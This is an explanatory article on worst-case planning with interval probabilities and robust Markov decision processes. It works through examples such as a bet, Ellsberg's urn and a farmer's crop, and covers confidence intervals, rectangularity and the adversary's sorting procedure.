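# Worst-case probabilities within known intervals: the zero-sum game between an adversary and a decision maker's policy

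## The decision maker, the intervals and the adversary

Max-min planning with interval probabilities is a method from decision theory for choosing a course of action when the exact probabilities are unknown. The decision maker has a lower and an upper bound for each unknown probability, perhaps from past outcomes or an expert's judgement, and no good reason to settle on one value in between. They score each course of action by its average payoff under the least favourable probabilities the bounds allow, then choose the one with the highest score. Economists, operations researchers and computer scientists have all developed versions of the method.

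### One bet

Suppose a person must choose between a safe option that pays 50 and a risky one that pays 100 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The person knows only that $p$ lies in the interval [0.4, 0.8].

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For the risky option that is $100p$, which could be anything from 40 to 80. A max-min chooser compares the lowest expected value of each option, 40 for the risky one and 50 for the safe one, and chooses the safe one. Someone who took the midpoint of the interval, $p = 0.6$, would value the risky option at 60 and choose it, but knowing the interval gives no reason to favor 0.6 over other values, and the safe option is better for any $p$ below 0.5.

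The same reasoning in the vocabulary of the field runs as follows. The person is the *decision maker*, and the rule by which the person acts is a *policy*. A policy may involve chance, so let $x$ be the probability with which the decision maker takes the risky option. The expected value is then

$$V(x,p) = 50(1-x) + 100px = 50 + x(100p - 50).$$

The values of $p$ that the decision maker has to reckon with form the *uncertainty set*, here the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.8. Now imagine an opponent, the *adversary*, who picks $p$ from that set and wants $V$ to be as low as possible. The adversary's *best response* to a policy is the $p$ that hurts it most. If $x$ is above zero, that is $p = 0.4$, and the policy's worst-case value is $50 - 10x$. If $x$ is zero, the adversary can do no harm, since the safe option pays 50 whatever $p$ is. The decision maker's task is the *max-min problem*

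$$\max_{0 \le x \le 1} \; \min_{0.4 \le p \le 0.8} V(x,p),$$

and its solution is $x = 0$, with a value of 50.

"Worst case" here refers to the probabilities, and the payoffs are still averaged. The risky option can pay nothing, yet its worst-case value is 40. Had the interval been [0.55, 0.8], the worst-case value would have been 55, and a max-min chooser would have taken the gamble despite the chance of losing. If $p$ is really 0.8, the cautious choice of the safe option gives up 30 on average, a shortfall that decision theorists call regret.

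### Why an opponent, and why the opponent moves second

The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In the bet, the decision maker receives $V$ and the adversary receives $-V$. This makes the resulting number a floor, because an opponent with any other aim might choose a $p$ that is bad for the decision maker but not the worst.

The decision maker moves first because they have to commit to a policy without seeing $p$. In *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the decision maker chooses a policy, the adversary observes it, and the adversary then picks the probabilities that make the reward smallest. If the order were reversed, the decision maker would see $p$ before betting and would take the risky option whenever $p$ exceeded 0.5.

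Reversing the order of play changes nothing in this bet. An adversary moving first would pick some $p$ of 0.5 or less, and the decision maker would end up with 50 again. In general, moving second never hurts and can help. John von Neumann proved that this advantage disappears if both players have finitely many options and may randomise. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) shows that it can remain when the options are infinite. For example, if two players each name a positive whole number and the higher number wins, a player who hears the other's number before choosing can always name a higher one.

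If the true $p$ lies in the interval, the policy earns at least its worst-case value on average, whether $p$ was set by an enemy, the weather or a factory's quality control. The adversary is a way of computing that guarantee, which is only as reliable as the interval. Wald, who treated the choice of a statistical procedure as a game against Nature, conceded that we can hardly attribute malice to Nature. He suggested only that an experimenter who does not know Nature's choice might reasonably "behave as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk".

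Wald had outlined the theory in 1939 and recognised its connection with games in 1945. His rule minimises the maximum risk, meaning expected loss, which is the same as the max-min rule with the sign reversed. He also found that, under fairly weak conditions, a policy chosen this way minimises expected loss under one particular distribution, which he called "least favorable". In the bet, an expected-value maximiser who believed that $p$ was 0.4 would choose the safe option.

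That is not a real belief, though. Suppose the same person is offered a second gamble that pays 100 if the event does not occur. Its expected value is $100(1-p)$, and the least favourable $p$ is now 0.8, which gives a worst-case value of 20. The person acts as though the event were unlikely when betting on it and likely when betting against it.

### Ellsberg's urn

Real people do something similar. Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, described an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. One ball is drawn, and a correct bet on its colour pays 1. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

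No single set of probabilities can justify both preferences. The first preference implies that black is less likely than red. In the second pair of bets yellow wins either way, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that black is more likely than red. In *Resolute Choice in Sequential Decision Problems with Multiple Priors*, Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard let the probability of black range from 0 to 2/3 and took the minimum expected value of each of the four bets.

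| Bet | Probability of winning | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | exactly 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | exactly 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rule now predicts both of the common preferences. Comparing only the worst payoffs would predict neither, because all four bets can pay nothing.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described people as acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply, not as expecting the worst. His rule takes a weighted average of the expected value under the person's best estimate and the worst-case value, where the weight $w$ on the first reflects the person's confidence in the estimate. In the opening bet, with 0.6 as the estimate, the risky option scores $60w + 40(1-w)$, which exceeds 50 when $w > 1/2$. At $w = 0$, the rule is pure max-min.

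The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which came out in a journal in 1989, gave the pure rule an axiomatic footing. They asked which preferences a person must have in order to rank every act $f$ by

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP,$$

where $u$ measures how much the person values each outcome and $C$ is a set of probability distributions. Most of their axioms are standard ones, such as consistency of rankings. Two are distinctive. *Certainty-independence* requires that blending two acts with the same sure thing, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that a person who is indifferent between two acts should like a random mixture of them at least as much as either.

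The urn illustrates the second axiom. Suppose the decision maker must name either black or yellow. Each has a worst-case value of 0, because the adversary can leave the named colour out of the urn. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a winning probability of 1/3 whatever the mix, because one fewer black ball means one more yellow ball. Without the coin, the order of moves matters, since the decision maker is guaranteed 0 when moving first and at least 1/3 when moving second. The coin raises the guarantee from moving first to 1/3, provided the adversary fixes the mix before the coin lands. The adversary may know that there will be a toss.

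In their theorem, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set $C$ from a person's preferences, so it need not match the evidence, including any measured intervals. They also offer a second reading, in which $C$ contains the distributions that are actually possible in a statistical problem and their axioms lead to Wald's criterion.

### Decisions that follow one another

Many decisions change the situation the decision maker will face next. The standard model for them is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In an MDP, the world is in one of several states. In each period the decision maker picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves at random to a next state. The probabilities of moving to each possible next state, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

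A policy has to cover every situation that could come up. In the most general form, it may use the whole history of states and actions. A *stationary* policy uses only the current state, and if it is also deterministic, it always takes the same action in that state. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that randomised policies can be awkward in practice, because it is hard to explain to a doctor why a random number should help decide a patient's treatment. When the transition probabilities are known, stationary deterministic policies are good enough for many objectives, including the one used here.

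That objective is the *discounted return*. For a policy $\pi$ and transition probabilities $P$ it is

$$R(\pi,P) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward the decision maker receives in period $t$, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 two periods from now counts as 81. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the paths that the policy and the probabilities could produce. The *value function* gives this same quantity for each starting state.

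Suppose the opening bet is offered again every period, with a discount factor of 0.9, and losing at the risky option ends the game for good. There are two states, in play and out, and being out is worth 0. Always taking the safe option while in play is worth $50 + 45 + 40.5 + \cdots = 500$. Taking one risky bet and then playing safe is worth $p(100 + 0.9 \times 500) = 550p$, which is only 440 even at $p = 0.8$. The single bet was worth taking for any $p$ above 0.5, but now $p$ would have to be above about 0.91, because a player who loses the bet also loses the payoffs from all later periods.

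An *interval MDP* is an MDP with an interval in place of each exact transition probability. The uncertainty set contains every assignment of probabilities that stays within these intervals and sums to one for each state and action. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this model as a game in which an agent selects actions and the adversary, usually called "nature" in this literature, selects the probabilities.

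### From uncertain transitions to robust planning

The idea reached operations research in the 1970s. In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, Satia and Lave (1973) adapted policy iteration to the game against an adversary. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They also solved the opposite problem, max-max, in which the unknown probabilities take the values best for the decision maker. In the opening bet, a max-max decision maker would value the risky option at 80 and take it. Satia and Lave used the optimistic and pessimistic solutions as upper and lower bounds in a Bayesian version of the problem.

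White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, allowed any finite set of linear inequalities on the probabilities. These include intervals, and White and Eldeib thought the approach suited statistical confidence limits and verbal statements about how likely something is. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, narrowed the model to upper and lower bounds, on rewards as well as transitions, and gave each state a range of values instead of a single value. In the opening bet, the risky option's value would range from 40 to 80. The bounds can come from lumping similar states together to shrink a large problem, rather than from ignorance, and the interval then reflects how much the lumped states differ. The longer journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), describes the model as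 an efficiently solvable special case of the earlier, more general ones.

This became an active field because of concern about errors in estimated transition probabilities. Analysts usually estimate these probabilities from past records and then plan as if the estimates were exact. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, warned that the best policy can be very sensitive to the estimates, so errors in them limit the practical use of MDPs. Iyengar shared this concern. He criticized earlier work on MDPs for not explaining where its sets of probabilities should come from, and for using models that took at least ten times as much effort to solve as an ordinary MDP. He built his own sets from statistical confidence regions, which require only modest extra computation, and acknowledged that Nilim and El Ghaoui had obtained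 those computational results first.

Iyengar objected that a 2002 report by the pair gave a step-by-step recursion for the worst case without proving that it yields the true worst-case value. His own proof needs an assumption called *rectangularity*, which means that the probabilities the adversary picks at one point do not restrict what it can pick later. He thought this assumption was not always appropriate and was especially troublesome for problems with no final date.

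## Setting the intervals and the adversary's rules

Most analysts get their sets of probabilities by recording how often someone took each action in each state and what happened next, then turning the counts into intervals.

### An interval from 200 trials

Suppose a repair crew has tried 200 times to restart a stalled machine and succeeded 120 times. The observed frequency $\hat p$ is 0.6, but the true probability of success, $p$, could be somewhat higher or lower. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far apart the two are likely to be. For $n$ independent trials with the same $p$,

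$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge h\right) \le 2e^{-2nh^2}.$$

Pick an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, set the right-hand side equal to it, and solve for the half-width:

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives $h = \sqrt{3.689/400} \approx 0.096$, so the interval is [0.504, 0.696]. The 95% means that if we repeatedly ran batches of 200 trials with the same fixed $p$, the interval would vary from batch to batch, but at least 95% of the batches would produce one that contains $p$.

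Hoeffding's formula gives the same width whatever the observed frequency, so its intervals are needlessly wide near 0 and 1, where frequencies vary little. The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. It excludes a value of $p$ if, under that value, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, is below $\alpha/2$. For 120 successes in 200 trials, it runs from about 0.53 to 0.67. For an outcome that never occurred in 200 trials, Hoeffding's interval extends up to 0.096 and the Clopper-Pearson interval only to about 0.018. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson in all its experiments because it is typically tighter. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves that a newer "scenario-based" way of fitting intervals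 is a weaker version of Clopper-Pearson.

### Many intervals and one guarantee

A sequential problem has many unknown probabilities, and the worst-case value is guaranteed to be a floor only if every interval contains its true probability. With 50 intervals at 95% each, two or three could be wrong on average. The usual remedy is the *union bound*, which says that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. Giving each of the 50 intervals an error rate of 0.001 therefore keeps the overall error rate to at most 0.05. The half-width becomes $\sqrt{\ln(2000)/400} \approx 0.138$, and the interval for the repair crew widens to [0.462, 0.738].

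This widens the intervals fairly little, because their width depends on the logarithm of the error rate. With fifty intervals, each is 44% wider than a single interval would be, and a little more than twice as many trials would restore the original width. If an action has only two outcomes, the interval for failure is the mirror image of the interval for success, so only one of them needs a share of the error budget. If nobody has ever tried an action in some state, its intervals there are [0, 1].

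The guarantee follows in a few lines. Let $P^*$ be the true probabilities, $\mathcal{U}$ the uncertainty set built from the data, and $\delta$ the overall error rate, so that $P^*$ lies in $\mathcal{U}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The worst-case value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$W(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi, P).$$

Whenever $P^*$ lies in $\mathcal{U}$, it is one of the assignments that the adversary could have picked, and the adversary picked the one that gives the lowest return. So $W(\pi) \le R(\pi, P^*)$, and therefore

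$$\Pr\left(R(\pi, P^*) \ge W(\pi) \text{ for every policy } \pi\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The inequality must hold for every policy because the decision maker chooses the policy after looking at the same data. This choice doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the inequality holds for all policies at once whenever $\mathcal{U}$ contains $P^*$. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, prove a guarantee of this kind for uncertainty sets learned from data.

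The guarantee also depends on the trials resembling future attempts. If an experienced crew made the 200 attempts and a new crew will make the next ones, the interval estimates the experienced crew's $p$, not the new crew's.

### Starting from an expert's judgement

An engineer who knows the machine might put the restart probability between 0.5 and 0.7 without any records. The guarantee then depends on the engineer being right. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, developed a method that can start from such an interval and revise it as observations arrive. Each starting interval comes with a range of strengths, which are the smallest and largest numbers of observations that the judgement is worth. After $N$ new trials with $k$ successes, an end of the interval at $L$ moves to

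$$L' = \frac{nL + k}{n + N},$$

where $n$ is one of the two strengths.

Suppose the engineer's judgement is worth 5 to 10 observations. If 12 of 20 new attempts succeed, the observed success rate lies inside the engineer's interval, so the method uses the larger strength, 10, and the interval becomes [0.57, 0.63]. If only 4 succeed, the rate lies outside the interval, so the method uses the smaller strength, 5, which gives the data more weight, and the interval becomes [0.26, 0.30]. In either case, both strengths then increase by 20.

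These intervals are narrow. Suilen and colleagues had no expert input in their experiments, so they started every unknown probability at [0.0001, 0.9999] with strengths of 5 and 10. After 120 successes in 200 trials, this interval becomes about [0.571, 0.619], a quarter of the width of Hoeffding's. But if $p$ is 0.6, an interval built this way from 200 trials contains it only about half the time. The intervals converge to a fixed $p$ in the long run, but the method gives no $1-\delta$ guarantee for a finite number of trials.

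They compared it with Hoeffding intervals, single best estimates, and UCRL2, a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose wide margins encourage exploration. The six simulated test problems included an aircraft-avoidance task, a slippery grid with traps and a choice among 99 gambles. In each round, the program gathered data with the policy that would be best under the most favourable probabilities, updated its model, and computed the max-min policy. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

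Linear updating was the first to find an optimal policy on all six problems, though Hoeffding intervals did about as well on two of them. One of those two was a chain of 30 states in which a failed step sends the player back to the start. A bad estimate led both methods astray there, but they recovered within about 100 runs, while UCRL2 took more than 100,000. Planning with single best estimates often overestimated how well its policy would perform, while the interval methods rarely did.

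The researchers then swapped the chain's probabilities partway through, so that the best action became the wrong one. They capped the strengths to limit the weight of old data. Linear updating was the only method that found the best policy both before and after the swap. They left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because their guarantee assumes that the probabilities never change.

Their Hoeffding formula needs correcting before reuse. It divides the half-width by the number of transitions, whereas the union bound requires dividing the error rate by that number. With 50 intervals, the printed formula would shrink a half-width of 0.096 to about 0.002, when the correct one would widen it to 0.138.

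### Looking at the data more than once

Refitting intervals as data arrive can raise the chance of error. Many programs sample, fit intervals, solve the model, and stop if the answer is precise enough. Otherwise, they sample more and fit new intervals, again allowing the full error rate. If one 95% interval comes from 100 trials and another from 200, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%.

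Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for all the standard intervals there is a true probability $p$ that, at small enough error rates, an interval recomputed after every trial is certain to miss at some point. This happens because the observed frequency keeps straying from $p$ by distances of the order of $\sqrt{\ln \ln n / n}$, while the interval shrinks slightly faster, like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A program that stops when its answer looks good may stop when the interval misses $p$. The paper lists the Hoeffding version of the 2022 method among those whose correctness proofs fail for this reason.

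The practical damage seems smaller. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case where the existing Hoeffding-based programs failed reliably, because Hoeffding's intervals are so wide. Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrower, and earlier work had shown that they fail for some settings when the stopping time depends on the data.

One fix is to spread the error budget over all the looks, for example by giving look $i$ an error rate of $6\delta/(\pi^2 i^2)$. These rates add up to at most $\delta$ however many looks there are. A better fix is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for every sample size, that are all correct together with probability $1-\delta$. These intervals are slightly wider than one meant for a single look, but the program can update after every observation and direct its sampling to where it still matters. On standard benchmark models, the older sound method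 needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while the best new method needed 1.3 times as many.

With a fixed batch of old records and one planned analysis, none of this is necessary, and the plain union bound will do.

### Tightening

Intervals for the outcomes of one action are not free of each other, because the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes, with intervals [0.1, 0.9], [0.2, 0.3] and [0.2, 0.4]. The last two outcomes together have a probability of at most 0.7, so the first has at least 0.3. They also have at least 0.4 together, so the first has at most 0.6. Its interval is really [0.3, 0.6]. In general, an interval $[l_i, u_i]$ tightens to

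$$\left[\max\Big(l_i,\; 1 - \sum_{j \ne i} u_j\Big),\;\; \min\Big(u_i,\; 1 - \sum_{j \ne i} l_j\Big)\right].$$

One pass over the original bounds is enough because each new end is attainable. The first outcome's probability reaches 0.6 when the other two are both 0.2, and 0.3 when they are 0.3 and 0.4.

Tightening does not change the uncertainty set, which already includes the sum-to-one condition, so it does not change the worst-case value. It does show which probabilities the bounds actually allow. The engineer wrote "10% to 90%" for the first outcome, but the intervals for the other two restrict it to a much narrower range, so the engineer may want to reconsider them. If the lower bounds add up to more than 1, or the upper bounds to less than 1, the intervals contradict each other and the set is empty. This cannot happen with Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals, because the observed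 frequencies always lie inside them and sum to one.

Other known links between probabilities can shrink the set itself. Suppose the chance of success is $\theta$ at one site and $\theta/2$ at another. Data from the first site put $\theta$ in [0.4, 0.6], and data from the second put $\theta/2$ in [0.25, 0.35], which means $\theta$ is in [0.5, 0.7]. Only values of $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.6 satisfy both, so the second interval shrinks to [0.25, 0.30].

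Schnitzer and colleagues do this for whole models. In a betting game with two unknown parameters and 2,613 different formulas for the transition probabilities, they simulated 100,000 plays and computed the worst- and best-case values of the truly optimal policy. With ordinary intervals, these values were 14.4 and 65.3, even after pooling the data behind identical formulas. With intervals that used the shared parameters, they were 25.8 and 28.7, at the same 99.9% confidence.

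The method depends on the formulas being right, and we can partly check them. If no parameter values fit all the intervals, then either some interval misses its true value, which happens with probability at most $\delta$, or the formulas are wrong.

### Which choices are linked

The intervals limit which probabilities the adversary may pick, but the analyst must also decide whether one pick restricts another. Suilen, Badings and colleagues illustrate this in their survey using a model with states 0, 1 and 2. In state 0 the decision maker can choose action $a$ or action $b$. Let $x$ be the probability that $a$ leads to state 1, $y$ the probability that $b$ does, and $z$ the probability of returning from state 2 to state 0. They give three possible uncertainty sets.

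| Set | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{U}_1$ | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mathcal{U}_2$ | 0.1 to 0.4 | $2x$ | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mathcal{U}_3$ | 0.1 to 0.4 | $2x$ | $x$ |

In $\mathcal{U}_1$ the adversary picks each number freely. Such a set is *(s,a)-rectangular*, meaning that it is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair:

$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{U}_{(s,a)}.$$

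In every interval MDP, the adversary can choose the probabilities for each action in each state separately, because the bounds and the sum-to-one condition only constrain the outcomes of one action in one state at a time. This rule suits cases where the unknowns have separate causes, such as two drugs that work in unrelated ways.

In $\mathcal{U}_2$ the condition $y = 2x$ links the two actions in state 0, but the values of $x$ and $y$ do not restrict $z$. The set is *s-rectangular*, a product with one factor per state, $\mathcal{U} = \prod_s \mathcal{U}_s$. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but not the other way round. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the first action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is the same unknown for both. A shopkeeper who can stock only one of two products faces this situation if $p$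 is the unknown share of customers who prefer the first.

In $\mathcal{U}_3$, the adversary's choice of $x$ also fixes $y$ and $z$. If it picks $x = 0.3$, then $y$ must be 0.6 and $z$ must be 0.3, so the set is not rectangular in either sense. Real examples include a robot whose worn wheels slip on every floor, and the Mars rover described by Schnitzer and colleagues, which uses the same two radio channels of unknown reliability at every position.

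Each set in the table contains the one below it, so for any policy the worst-case value never falls from $\mathcal{U}_1$ to $\mathcal{U}_3$. An analyst who ignores a real link therefore still gets a valid floor, though perhaps a needlessly low one.

### What the adversary sees, and whether it can change its mind

Tossing a coin helped with Ellsberg's urn because the adversary had to fix the mix before the coin landed. Similarly, in every state where a policy randomises, it can matter whether the adversary sees the action before choosing the probabilities. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, this makes no difference, since the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each action separately. If the set links the probabilities of different actions, as $\mathcal{U}_2$ does, the adversary may do more harm if it sees the action first. For s-rectangular sets, the usual convention is that the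 adversary does not see the action, though Suilen, Badings and colleagues note that authors often leave this unstated.

The convention fits a hidden fact that already exists when the decision maker acts, such as a patient's sensitivity to treatment, but not a thief who sees which door the guard has chosen.

If a state can recur, the analyst must also say whether the adversary has to repeat its earlier choice there. Iyengar called the uncertainty *static* if the adversary must repeat its choice and *dynamic* if it may choose again on each visit. Static uncertainty fits an unknown constant, such as the defect rate of a particular design, while dynamic uncertainty fits conditions that vary, such as weather or traffic. Determining whether the freedom to vary helps the adversary requires analyzing many steps.

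The answer also affects how the data can be used. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that $p$ stayed the same during the trials, so an interval fitted to last year's records may not contain a probability that has since drifted. An analyst who expects drift has to widen the interval by judgement or give old data less weight, as the capped strengths do.

### Impossible outcomes

If an outcome's interval starts at 0, the adversary can rule it out. With discounted rewards this makes little difference, because probabilities of 0 and 0.0001 give nearly the same value. It matters a great deal when the goal is to reach something eventually, without discounting. Someone who keeps tossing a coin until it lands heads will succeed with probability 1 if heads has any positive probability, and will never succeed otherwise. An observer cannot tell the two cases apart from any finite run of tails.

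The common rule is therefore that each transition must be possible under every assignment in the set or under none. Suilen and colleagues assume that the analyst knows which transitions exist, and give those a lower bound of 0.0001. This fits systems whose structure is known, such as a lift that cannot skip floors. The adversary can still cause long delays, because a coin with a 0.0001 probability of heads takes 10,000 tosses on average to land heads.

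If the structure is not known, a known minimum probability can take its place. Suppose the analyst knows that no real outcome has a probability below 0.05, and has seen two outcomes whose lower bounds are 0.50 and 0.46. These leave at most 0.04, which is too little for a third outcome. Kueffner and colleagues recommend using part of the error budget for this check before estimating anything else. They point out that without either the structure or a minimum probability, no finite amount of data can support a guarantee about what eventually happens.

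## Why the worst probabilities for a single choice lie at the interval ends

Once the analyst has set the intervals, the adversary picks probabilities from them. The simplest case is a single action followed by one uncertain event whose outcomes have known values.

Suppose a farmer is considering a crop that earns 0 in a dry season, 40 in a normal one and 100 in a wet one. The probability of a dry season lies in [0.1, 0.4], that of a normal season in [0.2, 0.5] and that of a wet season in [0.3, 0.6]. Let $v_i$ be the value of outcome $i$, $p_i$ its probability, and $l_i$ and $u_i$ the ends of its interval. The adversary's problem is

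$$\min_{p} \; \sum_i p_i v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad l_i \le p_i \le u_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

This is a *linear program*, meaning the quantity to minimise is a weighted sum of the unknowns and each constraint limits such a sum. General-purpose software can solve it, but it is also simple enough to solve by hand.

If the probabilities didn't have to sum to one, the adversary could choose each one separately. No value here is negative, so it would set every probability to its lower bound, for a total of 38. But those lower bounds, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, add up to only 0.6, so the adversary has to distribute the other 0.4 among the outcomes.

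### Filling the worst outcomes first

The adversary does the least good with that 0.4 by giving it to the worst outcomes:

1. Sort the outcomes from the lowest value to the highest.
2. Give each outcome its lower bound, and compute the probability left over, $B = 1 - \sum_i l_i$.
3. Raise the worst outcome's probability until it reaches its upper bound or $B$ runs out.
4. Do the same with the next worst outcome, and continue until nothing is left.

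For the farmer, $B$ is 0.4. The dry season takes 0.3 of it and reaches its upper bound of 0.4. The normal season takes the remaining 0.1 and rises to 0.3, and the wet season stays at its lower bound of 0.3. The worst case is therefore (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), worth $0 + 12 + 30 = 42$.

Sorting in the opposite direction gives the best case. The probability of a wet season then rises to 0.6, the normal season again takes the last 0.1, which brings it to 0.3, and the dry season stays at 0.1. This gives $0 + 12 + 60 = 72$, so the crop's expected value lies between 42 and 72.

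Buffet and Aberdeen, in *Robust Planning with (L)RTDP*, credit this procedure to Givan, Leach and Dean, who introduced the bounded-parameter model. It also fits in one formula. With the outcomes numbered from worst to best,

$$p_i = l_i + \min\Big\{u_i - l_i,\; \max\Big\{0,\; B - \sum_{j<i}(u_j - l_j)\Big\}\Big\}.$$

The sum is the amount that the worse outcomes could absorb. For the normal season it is 0.3, which leaves 0.1 of the 0.4. The software package *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) uses this form to compute the running sums once and then all the probabilities at the same time, on parallel hardware.

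### Why no other assignment is worse

To prove that the procedure works, we compare its result $p$ with any other assignment $q$ in the uncertainty set. Let $k$ be the outcome at which the leftover probability ran out. Then $p$ assigns the upper bound to every outcome worse than $k$ and the lower bound to every outcome better than $k$.

Both assignments sum to one, so if they differ, $q$ must give less than $p$ to some outcome $i$ and more than $p$ to some outcome $j$. Outcome $i$ cannot come after $k$ in the sorted list, because $p_i$ would then be the lower bound and $q_i$ could not be smaller. Outcome $j$ cannot come before $k$, because $p_j$ would then be the upper bound and $q_j$ could not be larger. So $i$ comes before $j$, and $v_i \le v_j$.

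Suppose we move probability $\varepsilon$ from $j$ to $i$ in $q$, stopping when one of the two matches $p$. The expected value changes by $\varepsilon(v_i - v_j)$, which is zero or negative. The new assignment still sums to one and respects the intervals, and it agrees with $p$ on at least one more outcome. Repeating this step at most $n-1$ times, where $n$ is the number of outcomes, turns $q$ into $p$ without raising the expected value. So $q$ is no worse for the decision maker than $p$.

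Under $q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, the farmer's expected payoff is 62. Moving 0.2 of probability from the wet season to the dry one lowers it by $0.2 \times 100 = 20$, which gives the worst case of 42.

A different argument gives a quick check of the number itself. Because the probabilities sum to one, for any number $t$

$$\sum_i p_i v_i = t + \sum_i p_i (v_i - t).$$

Minimising each term on the right separately gives a floor that no assignment can go below. Outcomes worth less than $t$ get their upper probability bounds, and outcomes worth more get their lower bounds. With $t = 0$, the floor is the 38 from before. With $t = 40$, it is $40 + 0.4 \times (-40) + 0.3 \times 60 = 42$, which the procedure attains, so 42 is the minimum. Setting $t$ to the value of outcome $k$ always makes the floor equal the minimum.

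### What "at the ends" means

For any values, and any intervals that do not contradict each other, some worst-case assignment puts the probability of every outcome except at most one at an end of its interval. The exception takes whatever probability is left. In the farmer's case it is the normal season, which has probability 0.3 in an interval from 0.2 to 0.5.

An exception is often unavoidable. There are eight ways to set all three seasons' probabilities to interval ends, and they give totals of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5. None of these totals is 1, so a program that tried only the interval ends would find no valid assignment.

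If the intervals are tight, the adversary always gives the worst outcome its upper-bound probability, because tightening has already removed any probability that the other outcomes' lower bounds rule out. Likewise, the best outcome always gets its lower bound. Only an outcome of intermediate value can have a probability strictly inside its interval. With just two outcomes, neither is intermediate, so both probabilities are at interval ends, which is why the adversary in the opening bet chose $p = 0.4$.

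When intervals are loose, a probability can't always reach the ends of its interval. If success has the interval [0.4, 0.8] and failure has [0.1, 0.7], failure can't have probability 0.7, because success has at least 0.4. The procedure gives failure 0.6, which is the upper end of its tightened interval, [0.2, 0.6].

At least one worst case has this form, but others may not. Buffet and Aberdeen note that if several outcomes have the same value as outcome $k$, there may be infinitely many equally bad assignments. Suppose the crop earned 40 in both wet and normal seasons. The adversary would still give the dry season 0.4, but could divide the other 0.6 in many ways. The assignments (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.25, 0.35) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) are all worth 24, and the second has two probabilities strictly inside their intervals.

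Further constraints can force more than one probability away from the ends of their intervals. Suppose the farmer also knows that a normal season is at least as likely as a dry one. This excludes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the worst remaining assignment is (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), with an expected value of 44. The probabilities of the dry and normal seasons are now both strictly inside their intervals. The problem is still a linear program, but the sorting procedure no longer solves it.

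Instead of intervals, some analysts start from a single best estimate and limit the total error, meaning the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. According to a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, the adversary then adds half of the permitted error to the probability of the worst outcome and takes the same amount from the best outcomes. If the farmer's estimate is (0.2, 0.35, 0.45) and the total error is at most 0.2, the adversary moves 0.1 from wet to dry, which gives (0.3, 0.35, 0.35), worth 49 instead of 59. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, show that under such a limit one outcome gains probability, at most one loses only part of its probability, some may fall to zero, and the rest (possibly most, if there are many outcomes) stay exactly at their estimates.

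### Corners

The endpoint claim follows from a general fact about linear programs. The minimum over a bounded set with flat sides always occurs at a corner, or *vertex*, which is a point that does not lie between two other points of the set. The expected value at any other point is a weighted average of the values at two points on either side of it, so one of those two is at least as bad for the decision maker.

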